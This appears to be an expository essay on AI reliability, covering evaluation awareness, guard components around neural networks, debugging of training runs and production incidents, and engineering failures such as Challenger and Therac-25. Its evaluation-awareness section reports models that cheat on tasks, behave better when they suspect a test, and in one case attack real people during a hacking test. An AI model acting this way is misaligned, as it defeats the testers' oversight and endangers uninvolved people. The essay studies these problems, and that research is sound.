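Steinhardt thought that such an AI would be "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would not last long enough to become powerful. Amodei agreed that the AI in the example was strangely brittle. He suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make disabling mistakes about how the world works, so being safe and working well might go together to some extent.

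Yudkowsky worried that an AI's goal could differ from what its programmers wanted, rather than that its beliefs could be mistaken. Contact with reality either corrects mistaken beliefs or makes the system break down. Nothing similar corrects an unintended goal, and a system can pursue one while understanding the world perfectly well. He argued that an AI can therefore work without being safe, although he granted that a safe AI has to work.

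Steinhardt's reply works well for failures of competence, since a system that breaks whenever something changes will break early and often. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's example, in which the AI handles the change very well. But that example assumes a crude goal that has gone unnoticed, and Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt also doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI, and developers have built today's most capable systems by statistical learning. The attacks by Claude models in 2026 don't clearly support either side. The models were competent enough to break into real systems, so brittleness had not protected anyone. However, Anthropic blamed recklessness and did not report a hidden goal that greater power had brought out.

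Everyone agreed that a general AI's behavior was much harder to predict than a Mars rover's. Amodei saw the disagreement as being about how to respond to that complexity. Engineers could try harder to get formal proofs, hoping for something like a 99.999% guarantee, or they could move away from proofs and think more statistically. Steinhardt accepted this description and favored the statistical approach. Yudkowsky accepted it only in part. He thought existing formal logic fit the outside world poorly, and wanted proofs about an AI's reasoning, especially about the changes it makes to itself. He doubted that testing could justify even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, pointed out that rover engineers already combine proofs of some properties with statistical tests and redundant hardware.

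### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models can now recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. People sometimes behave differently when they know that psychologists are studying them, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about AI. A model might hide an ability or act more obediently than it would in ordinary use. Testers couldn't remove that difference just by running more trials, because it would come partly from the model itself.

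Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warned in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some properties on which oversight depends were weakening faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026, the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

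Suppose testers see 10,000 clean runs, and the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of them. Only the other 400 runs directly show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. For those runs, the 3/*n* bound is 3 in 400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times as high as the bound for all 10,000. Even 0.75% may be too low, because the 400 runs are not a random sample of ordinary use.

Testers can't tell from the 96% figure alone how much to discount their results. A model can consider that it might be in a test and dismiss the idea, or behave the same way whatever it believes. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, and if it does so about as often and with the same effect, the tests still resemble ordinary work. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the suspicion changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that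 Anthropic has hardly done this for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but the company said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

The available evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. On this evidence, what a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it recognizes the test, and a test can make a model look less safe than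 it is.

In a small experiment that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls very tentative, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Testers therefore can't assume that a correction for this effect measured on one model will suit the next.

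According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 very often recognized when it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior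 as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior deserves more suspicion, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

### Combining tests with knowledge of the design

Aircraft do meet their safety targets, although nobody tests them for 115,000 years. The even-chance rule applies only to people who know nothing else about a system. Aircraft engineers analyze the hazards, keep the critical parts simple and check the design against its requirements, so even before they start counting failures, they have grounds to believe that the system contains few faults or none.

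Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a system has no faults. They don't know how often a fault would cause failures, so they assume the rate that makes their prediction most pessimistic. After *n* hours without failure, the probability of another *n* without failure is still almost 99%, and the probability of another 10*n* is about 96%. Without that initial confidence, these figures would be about 50% and 9%. Most of the confidence comes from the design work, which made the engineers 95% sure before they ran any tests, so if that judgment was wrong, the prediction is too.

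Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a manufacturer can build on such knowledge in stages. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, so about 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can justify using it for that year. The first year's record then helps justify using it in the second, when more copies are running. Early users face more risk than later ones, though each stage has to meet the safety target. The manufacturer must also argue that the next year will resemble the last.

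A trained neural network offers much weaker grounds for the initial 95%, because nobody designed its mechanism and engineers can't yet inspect it thoroughly. Developers can appeal to other evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its safety argument partly on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the current ones, alongside tests and monitoring. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

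Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the network as little as possible. They surround it with simpler components that check its outputs and can block a dangerous action or switch to a safe backup. If one of these components also uses machine learning, a simpler one checks it, and so on until engineers can verify the last component by conventional means.

One calculation for such an arrangement uses the probability that the guard is perfect, meaning that it has no faults. Suppose tests show that an AI component fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and engineers put the chance that the guard contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. A dangerous failure requires both an AI failure and a faulty guard, so its probability is at most 1 in a million. Unlike the argument for three voting programs, this calculation doesn't require failures to be independent, because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend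 on the input. Even if a context change made the AI fail every time, the probability of a dangerous failure would still be at most 1 in 1,000.

However, the guard needs a definition of what counts as dangerous and a way to detect it. A car's guard can calculate whether the car has room to stop, but only if it has the positions of other vehicles. Finding those positions may require the same kind of learned component that the guard is supposed to protect against. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensor and limiting each component to conditions in which engineers have good evidence that it works.

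General-purpose AI is harder still, since nobody can write a short list of everything a model must never do. For such systems, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, the ability to recover from failures and adapt after them. They don't think this approach applies directly where a failure would be irreversible.

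## Debugging, from symptom to cause

Debugging means finding the fault behind a failure and repairing it. The search usually starts at a high level of abstraction, with a wrong output or a user's complaint, and ends at a lower one, with a line of code, a setting or a wire. People can make a failure go away without finding its cause. For example, the four-bit adder with the broken carry wire returns 4 for 5 + 3. An engineer could add a rule that returns 8 for those two inputs, but the adder would still get 95 other pairs wrong.

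### From failure back to fault

In *Fixing the Defect*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller uses his own terms for the chain from fault to error to failure. A defect in the code causes an infection, which is a wrong value in memory that can spread to other values before anything visibly fails. Programmers follow this chain backward, and at each link they must check that the value is wrong and that changing it makes the failure disappear.

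A fix that only makes the symptom disappear can mislead programmers. In one of Zeller's examples, a bank program gets the balance of account 123 wrong, so a programmer adds a line that increases that balance by 45.67. The balance is now right, but nobody knows where the 45.67 went missing or whether other accounts have the same problem.

Programmers need to reproduce the failure before they can follow the chain. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a later change made any difference. Then they shrink the failing case. If a 1,000-line document crashes a word processor, they can delete half of it and see whether the rest still causes a crash. Sometimes neither half does, because the crash depends on one line from each, and they have to remove smaller pieces. A technique called delta debugging automates this.

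Next they form a hypothesis about the cause, predict what they should see if it is true, and check. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* works through a program that should sort numbers but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11. The programmer first confirms that the 0 is in memory, which rules out a printing mistake. The next hypothesis, that the sorting routine received a correct list and corrupted it, is false because the routine received three entries: 11, 14 and a stray 0. Changing the length from 3 to 2 by hand gives the right output. The wrong length came from the line that called the routine, and correcting that line removes the failure. The programmer now has what Zeller calls a diagnosis, a theory that explains the earlier observations and correctly predicts new ones.

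A programmer who stopped one step earlier might have changed the sorting routine to ignore the last entry, a kind of repair Zeller calls "ignorant surgery". The program would then have printed 11 and 14, but the routine would have failed whenever another part of the program passed it a list of the correct length.

In algorithmic debugging, a tool guides the search down through the levels of a program. It shows the programmer an intermediate result, and the programmer judges whether that result is correct. If it is wrong, the tool shows the results that went into it, and this continues until they find a step with correct inputs and a wrong output. Zeller doubts that this works for large programs, because nobody can say whether four megabytes of a compiler's output are correct. Trained neural networks pose a more basic problem, since nobody has specified what their intermediate values should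 be.

### Bisection

When a system used to work and now fails, engineers can search its history for the change that broke it. Suppose there have been 1,000 changes since the last version known to be good. The engineers test the version halfway through. If it fails, the change responsible is among the first 500, and otherwise it is among the last 500. Each test halves the number of changes left to consider, so ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. A million changes would take 20 tests.

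This method, called bisection, assumes that every version can run, that each test gives the right verdict, and that the failure persists once it has appeared. Suppose change 200 introduces a fault, change 400 hides it, and change 700 exposes it again. Version 500 passes and version 1,000 fails, so bisection leads to change 700 instead of change 200, which introduced the fault.

Intermittent failures make a binary search over versions unreliable, because a faulty version can pass its test. If a faulty version fails on average once in 1,000 runs, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without failing. When five of the ten versions tested are faulty, the chance of recognizing all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Missing one sends the rest of the search to the wrong half of the remaining versions. With 6,000 runs per version, the chance of recognizing all five rises to almost 99%,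 but the ten tests could take nearly 60,000 runs.

### When a fault counts as fixed

A fault counts as fixed when engineers know how it caused the failure, the repair removes the failure, and undoing the repair brings the failure back. Confirming the fix matters because the programmer may have understood only a symptom, according to 2014 course slides from the University of Washington. The University of New South Wales guide *If You Didn’t Fix It, It Ain’t Fixed* recommends applying the repair to a clean copy of the code, because leftover debugging code can hide a bug by changing the program's timing or memory layout.

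For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a few hundred clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked. Even if it did nothing, 1,000 clean runs in a row would happen 37% of the time. It takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 5%, which is the 3/*n* bound. If the failure then doesn't return in several thousand more runs with the repair undone, something else probably stopped it, such as different data or a less busy machine.

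Engineers sometimes can't fix a fault because the code belongs to someone else or the change is too risky. Zeller accepts workarounds in such cases, as long as programmers mark them as temporary. He also recommends checking whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere and warns that a failure may have a second cause.

### Bugs that vanish when examined

The computer scientist Jim Gray distinguished Bohrbugs from Heisenbugs. A Bohrbug is predictable, like Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, disappears or changes when someone examines it. *CMPSCI 691ST Systems* (Uppal, 2011) gives the example of a program that fails in normal use but works in debugging mode, because that mode often clears the memory before the program starts. A Heisenbug may still be deterministic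 but depend on conditions that nobody recorded, such as timing or what an earlier program left in memory.

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analyzed failures of a commercial fault-tolerant system and observed that faults in production software are often transient. We should expect this, since repeatable faults are the easiest for testers to find and remove before release. Trying again often works against a transient fault, or Heisenbug, but not against a repeatable one, or Bohrbug. Gray therefore recommended pairing each process with a backup that can take over, and grouping changes to data so that either all of them take effect or none do. These measures keep a bank's computers running, which may be what the bank most needs, but they leave the fault in place.

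### Why training is harder to debug

A program that trains a neural network can contain a serious fault and still finish normally, producing a model that is worse than it should be. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 such silent errors with known causes. About a third came from users' code and another third from the software frameworks it relied on. The rest came from mathematical routines, compilers, hardware and other sources.

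One of them affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that took 3.5 months to train on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). The model was too large for one GPU, so its developers split most layers across several but gave each GPU its own copy of some small layers. These copies were supposed to stay identical. They diverged because of a bug in gradient clipping, which limits the size of each adjustment to the weights. Only the first GPU clipped the adjustments to its copy. Nothing crashed, and the loss, the usual measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, looked normal. The developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

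Changes also interact. Training BLOOM in one 16-bit number format had repeatedly made the loss explode, so its developers switched to another format and clipped the gradients. The silent bug was in the code that clipped gradients for the new format.

Developers usually look for faults in a training run by comparing its loss curve with that of a run they trust. But *TTrace* (2025) shows a faulty run whose loss stayed close to a correct run's for many steps. Even when they separate, the curves don't show the cause. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance that triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days switching features on and off without progress. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few rows of one table, and only for rare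 patterns of input.

The tool OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run operation by operation and reports the first place where the results differ by even one bit. Developers have to start both runs from the same data and random seeds and control other harmless sources of variation, or the first difference may be meaningless. They also need a reference run without the fault, since two runs with the same repeatable fault can match perfectly. OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 production bugs in minutes rather than days, including 11 that had resisted earlier attempts.

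### TrainCheck

TrainCheck, by Jiang and colleagues, checks rules that should hold throughout training, such as "copies of the same layer stay equal", and doesn't need a second copy of the run. The researchers had expected to need rules about probabilities because training is so random, but much of the randomness matters only at the level of the loss. Two copies of a layer, for example, should be equal whatever data the model sees. The rules therefore describe training at a level below the loss but above individual lines of code.

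TrainCheck infers these rules from example programs that are believed to work. It records what the programs do and proposes rules from a few templates: two values must match, one operation must take place during another, or operations must come in a certain order. It then looks for a condition that separates the cases where each rule holds from those where it fails. In one example run, the rule that weights are equal across GPUs failed 38 times for each time it held, because most layers were split, so a statistical filter would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule held for exactly the weights marked as not split. BLOOM's bug violated this narrower rule, which TrainCheck could learn from a run on two GPUs.

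TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors that Jiang and colleagues had reproduced, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close in the other eight. Detectors that monitored the loss and similar signals found two of the errors in total, both in models that had stopped learning. In the reproduction of BLOOM's bug, clipping began in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third, based on a difference of 0.00000001 in a single value.

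TrainCheck also helped diagnose six previously unknown bugs. In one case, a user's model had stopped learning after a change to run it on several GPUs. TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, 52 of them relevant. Those 52 showed that the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, was updating nothing. The user had created the optimizer before another piece of software replaced the weights, so it still held the old ones.

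The test used small reproductions rather than the original runs. Jiang and colleagues had chosen the templates after studying silent errors, but 14 of the 20 test errors came from outside that study. Detection depends on having suitable examples. With five tutorial programs picked at random, it averaged 76% on the errors that TrainCheck could catch. The tool missed a run that stopped early because its steps were miscounted, and another that saved its results incorrectly. It isn't meant to find poor design choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate, which can spoil a model without breaking any rule.

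### Three faults behind one complaint

Debugging becomes difficult when several faults overlap, as Anthropic found with Claude in August and September 2025. Users' complaints came from three faults that began within about three weeks of each other.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request routing | August 5 | Short requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) | Sonnet 4 | New routing logic from September 4 |
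| Server configuration | August 25 | Unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, causing stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler | August 26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12, then a different routine |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Some people therefore had a bad experience for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing. Complaints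 jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routine change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions had gone through the same routing in early August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had answered all eight wrong, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, which is well within the usual noise. Engineers could have learned more from the failing conversations, but the company's privacy rules limited their access unless users had submitted the conversations as feedback. This made the failure hard to reproduce.

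The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token even when its settings required it to choose that token every time. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps of the calculation to 32 bits, so the most probable token could differ between steps. On August 26, 2025, they released a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

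The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, Claude used an approximate routine to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the compiled routine returned completely wrong results. The fault behaved like a Heisenbug, because the results changed depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that failed on Google's AI chips but worked on ordinary processors.

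Bisection would have led to the August 26 release, and rolling that release back did help. But the release had only exposed the compiler fault. The engineers had been right about the precision mismatch, but that didn't rule out another cause. Removing the workaround was a useful test of whether their repair was complete, but they ran it on a system that people were using.

Anthropic then switched to an exact routine, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and worked with the compiler's developers on a repair. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, so it remains unclear whether that model was affected, but the company rolled back the change there as a precaution. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reported that the company had acted on all the root causes.

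### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of the company's models to the way it had trained them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in harmless metaphors. The company didn't find this especially alarming, but the habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so they averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

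The investigators then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. As the habit grew during training with the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a loop in which a model's rewarded answers became examples for further training.

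OpenAI removed a likely cause of the habit for future models by dropping the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. For that model, OpenAI treated the symptom by adding an instruction to its programming assistant, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The evidence for the cause is good but incomplete. OpenAI found a reward that favored the habit and a plausible way for the habit to spread, but did not report training the same model with and without that reward. That experiment, the equivalent of undoing the repair, would be very expensive for a large model.

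### Does debugging force people to understand AI?

In a 2013 conversation, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether developers would come to understand their AI systems in the course of building them (MIRI, 2014). Steinhardt argued that getting a system to work requires people to "debug the damn thing", which makes it transparent to some degree. He expected larger systems to create more need for automated ways of understanding them. Yudkowsky replied that "the primary pressure is toward optimizing performance", with understanding second. He thought that if a system was too difficult to understand, developers would give up trying and use it anyway. But he granted that most of the pressure for transparency came from debugging, and Steinhardt agreed that putting performance ahead of understanding was a problem.

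Steinhardt was right that debugging would lead to better tools. TrainCheck and OpGuard exist because loss curves weren't enough to debug large training runs. During the goblin investigation, OpenAI built new tools for auditing its models' behavior, and Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations after its three faults. But these tools mostly show what happens in code, rewards and outputs. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward without explaining how the weights produced them, and Anthropic's faults weren't in the weights.

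The order of events fits Yudkowsky's view better. Anthropic used the approximate routine because it was fast, and found its fault only after answers had got worse. OpenAI measured the goblin habit in November but found its cause only after the habit had grown. Both companies investigated seriously once they saw a problem, and Anthropic gave up some speed to fix its fault.

Debugging creates much less pressure to understand a system that seems to work. Yudkowsky once suggested that a bank's neural network might reject black applicants even if the bank hid their race from it, because the network could use other information that correlates with race. He later said something like this had since happened. If the loans are profitable, the bank may not notice that there is anything to debug.

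## Small faults that nobody has explained

When a system has a small fault but keeps working, the people who run it must decide whether to look for the cause or carry on. NASA faced this decision repeatedly with the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster consisted of segments joined end to end, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. After several flights, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. The Shuttle had returned safely each time, and officials kept approving flights. In January 1986 a joint leaked during *Challenger*'s launch, and all seven people on board died.

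### The O-ring argument

Feynman thought officials had drawn the wrong conclusion from the earlier flights. His argument has four steps:

1. The designers did not expect the O-rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as they had predicted.
2. Their understanding of the joint was therefore wrong or incomplete somewhere, and nobody knew where.
3. Only a correct understanding could have told them how severe the erosion might become, so they had no limit for the next flight.
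4. The earlier flights had come back because the erosion happened to be small enough. They did not show any margin of safety.

He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Engineers can often predict an effect from past measurements without knowing its cause, so the easiest claim to challenge is that nobody knows how bad an unexplained fault can get. But the O-ring damage differed between flights and between joints, and nobody knew what made it worse, so engineers couldn't tell whether the next launch would resemble the earlier ones. *Challenger* then launched in weather about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier launch, and rubber fills a gap more slowly when it is cold.

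The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before that launch, but at 95% confidence, that record by itself rules out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, low enough to launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. They could have justified that figure only with a thorough understanding of the machine, and the eroded rings were evidence that they lacked it.

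### The "safety factor of three"

On a flight a year before the accident, erosion reached one-third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring a full radius deep before it failed. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected that engineers use "safety factor" to mean something else. If a bridge must carry 100 tons, its designers might make it strong enough for 300, to allow for unexpectedly heavy loads or weak spots in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under 100 tons, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the designers meant it to carry that load without damage. With the O-rings, officials had divided the damage that would destroy a ring by the damage they had already seen. That ratio was reassuring only if the next flight couldn't do three times as much damage, and they didn't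 know whether it could.

Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. It used reasonable physics to calculate the heat of a gas jet, but its formula for the erosion came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. The formula made erosion proportional to the heat raised to the power 0.58, so the heat would have to increase more than sixfold to triple the erosion. Feynman saw "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value. If the real erosion can be twice the prediction, doubling the heat is enough to destroy the ring, because 2^0.58 is about 1.5, and one-third of the radius times 1.5 times 2 is the full radius. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty, and blow-by showed that a ring might fail without eroding through.

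### When people can live with an anomaly

Taken strictly, the O-ring argument would rule out using almost any complex machine. The Shuttle flew with thousands of waivers, and an operator who investigated every oddity would never finish. People also took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

Feynman did not take the argument that far. Cracks had appeared in the turbine blades of the Shuttle engine's fuel pump. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civilian aircraft engines, counted any such crack as a failure. NASA counted only a broken blade, and relied on inspections between flights to find cracked ones. Feynman accepted that this might be safe, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking off. But he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough. The FAA was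 considering a rule that would allow for the time a crack takes to grow, if engineers used known models, stayed within a known range of experience and had thoroughly tested the materials. In his view, the Shuttle's engine met none of these conditions.

NASA's time limit for the blades shows how easily people can lose a safety margin while appearing to keep it. NASA had adopted a rule from civil aviation that required two samples to last twice the permitted time. But it set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The engine with those cracks had last been seen without them at 1,100 seconds, so they could have formed at any time between the two inspections, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials defended the limit by citing one engine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had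 run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

A backup can make an unexplained fault harmless, but only if the fault can't also disable the backup. Each joint in the space shuttle's boosters had a second O-ring behind the first, but NASA stopped counting it as a reliable backup in 1982 because the joint could open under pressure and leave both rings unable to seal. Cold also affects both rings.

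Engineers can therefore reasonably live with an unexplained anomaly when something else limits the harm. They may understand how the anomaly grows, even if they don't know how it starts, and inspect often enough to catch it. They may have a backup that works in a different way. Or they may have a long record under conditions that won't change, and failures mild enough to learn from. The O-rings had none of this protection. The damage to them varied for unknown reasons, and a failed joint could kill everyone on board.

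### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. It treated some patients with a weak electron beam and others with X-rays, which it made by hitting a metal target with a beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the target into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive a fatal dose.

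*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a series of radiation overdoses. After one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed that part of the machine, and announced that safety had improved by at least a factor of 100,000. AECL also admitted that it wasn't sure of the cause. Four more patients received overdoses after the change.

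Two of them were patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where the physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the failure. It happened when an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, too quickly for part of the software to register the change. In January 1987 a different software fault caused the last overdose. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable. Repairing the switch could not have fixed either fault.

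AECL's factor of 100,000 was at best a claim about the suspected switch, and applying it to the whole machine assumed that the switch had caused the accident. The company had only a plausible story to support that assumption. Nobody had made the failure appear or disappear, so the repair would have failed the usual test for a true fix. Operators had also grown used to unexplained stops. At one clinic the machine showed a dose-rate error about 40 times on some days, usually because the dose was too low, and people who see a message that often without anyone being harmed soon stop treating it as a warning.

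### The Pentium division fault

Engineers fully explained a fault in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when he got slightly inconsistent results. He spent months ruling out his own program and other hardware before he blamed the processor. To divide, the chip looked up values in a table, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. As a result, the chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

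Intel estimated that the fault would affect one in nine billion random divisions, or a typical spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip but also made a rival processor, said it could be once in 24 days. The companies made different assumptions about how many divisions people do and which numbers they use, so each estimate could be correct for some users.

The explanation provided a limit that didn't depend on these assumptions. Mathematicians showed that only divisors with a particular pattern of binary digits, about one in 200, could cause an error, and they calculated how large the error could be. Programmers then wrote software that recognized these divisors and multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the answer unchanged but avoids the missing entries. With this software, people could safely keep using a faulty Pentium, which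 is consistent with Feynman's argument. Intel still offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

### Processors that silently compute wrong results

Some processor faults are harder to explain than the Pentium's. Individual chips sometimes return wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor at Facebook with one bad core. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, although it got 1.1^52 right. A program that used this kind of calculation to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and lost them.

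Large training runs use so many chips that such errors become routine. Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025) describes software that repeats a training step whenever it detects signs of possible corruption. The calculation is deterministic, so a healthy chip should produce exactly the same result both times. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed a real hardware fault. That is roughly one corrupted step in 6,700, not counting any that the software didn't flag.

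*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared faulty machines from a cloud provider with healthy ones doing the same work. Most errors in individual calculations were fairly small. Even so, models trained on faulty machines could end up with different weights from those trained on healthy ones, and in some cases the loss spiked.

Google can tolerate these faults without knowing why a particular chip fails, because repeating a step reveals the fault whatever its cause, and Google can then remove the chip from the run. This protection requires a way to recognize a wrong answer, and for arithmetic a second calculation is enough.

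### Faults in beliefs and faults in values

Repeating the calculation doesn't help when the fault is in the system's goals. Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 conversation that MIRI published that contact with reality corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. If an AI believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error, which he summed up as "reality bites back". But if someone alters 10% of its utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes by how much the AI wants them), the other 90% can't detect the fault, because no observation can contradict a goal.

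Steinhardt asked why values should be so different. He suggested that instead of a fixed list of goals, an AI could have a rule for working out what it should want from evidence, which he and Yudkowsky called a "meta-utility function". If that rule is right, the AI's goals are conclusions about the world like any others, and whatever corrects its other mistakes should correct these too. Researchers were already doing something similar on a small scale, with programs that inferred which kinds of road people preferred from how they drove. Yudkowsky replied that people had classified the roads in advance, so the program only had to choose among goals that its designers had already described.

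Steinhardt also argued that people would have strong incentives to get this rule right well before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years.

Later in the conversation, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing. Steinhardt thought that an AI would need a concept of what people want, if only to predict them, but he granted that nothing would automatically connect this concept to the AI's actions. He also agreed that "information about the world cannot tell you what values you should have", unless someone ties values to something that gives feedback. Yudkowsky worried that the easiest feedback to use is human approval, which an AI can also get by fooling people.

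The two sides largely agreed that a system won't detect a fault in its own values. Someone outside the system has to notice it, and can do so only if the feedback covers the behavior that has gone wrong. This claim is narrower than the claim that such faults stay hidden, and it is easier to test.

### A reversed sign

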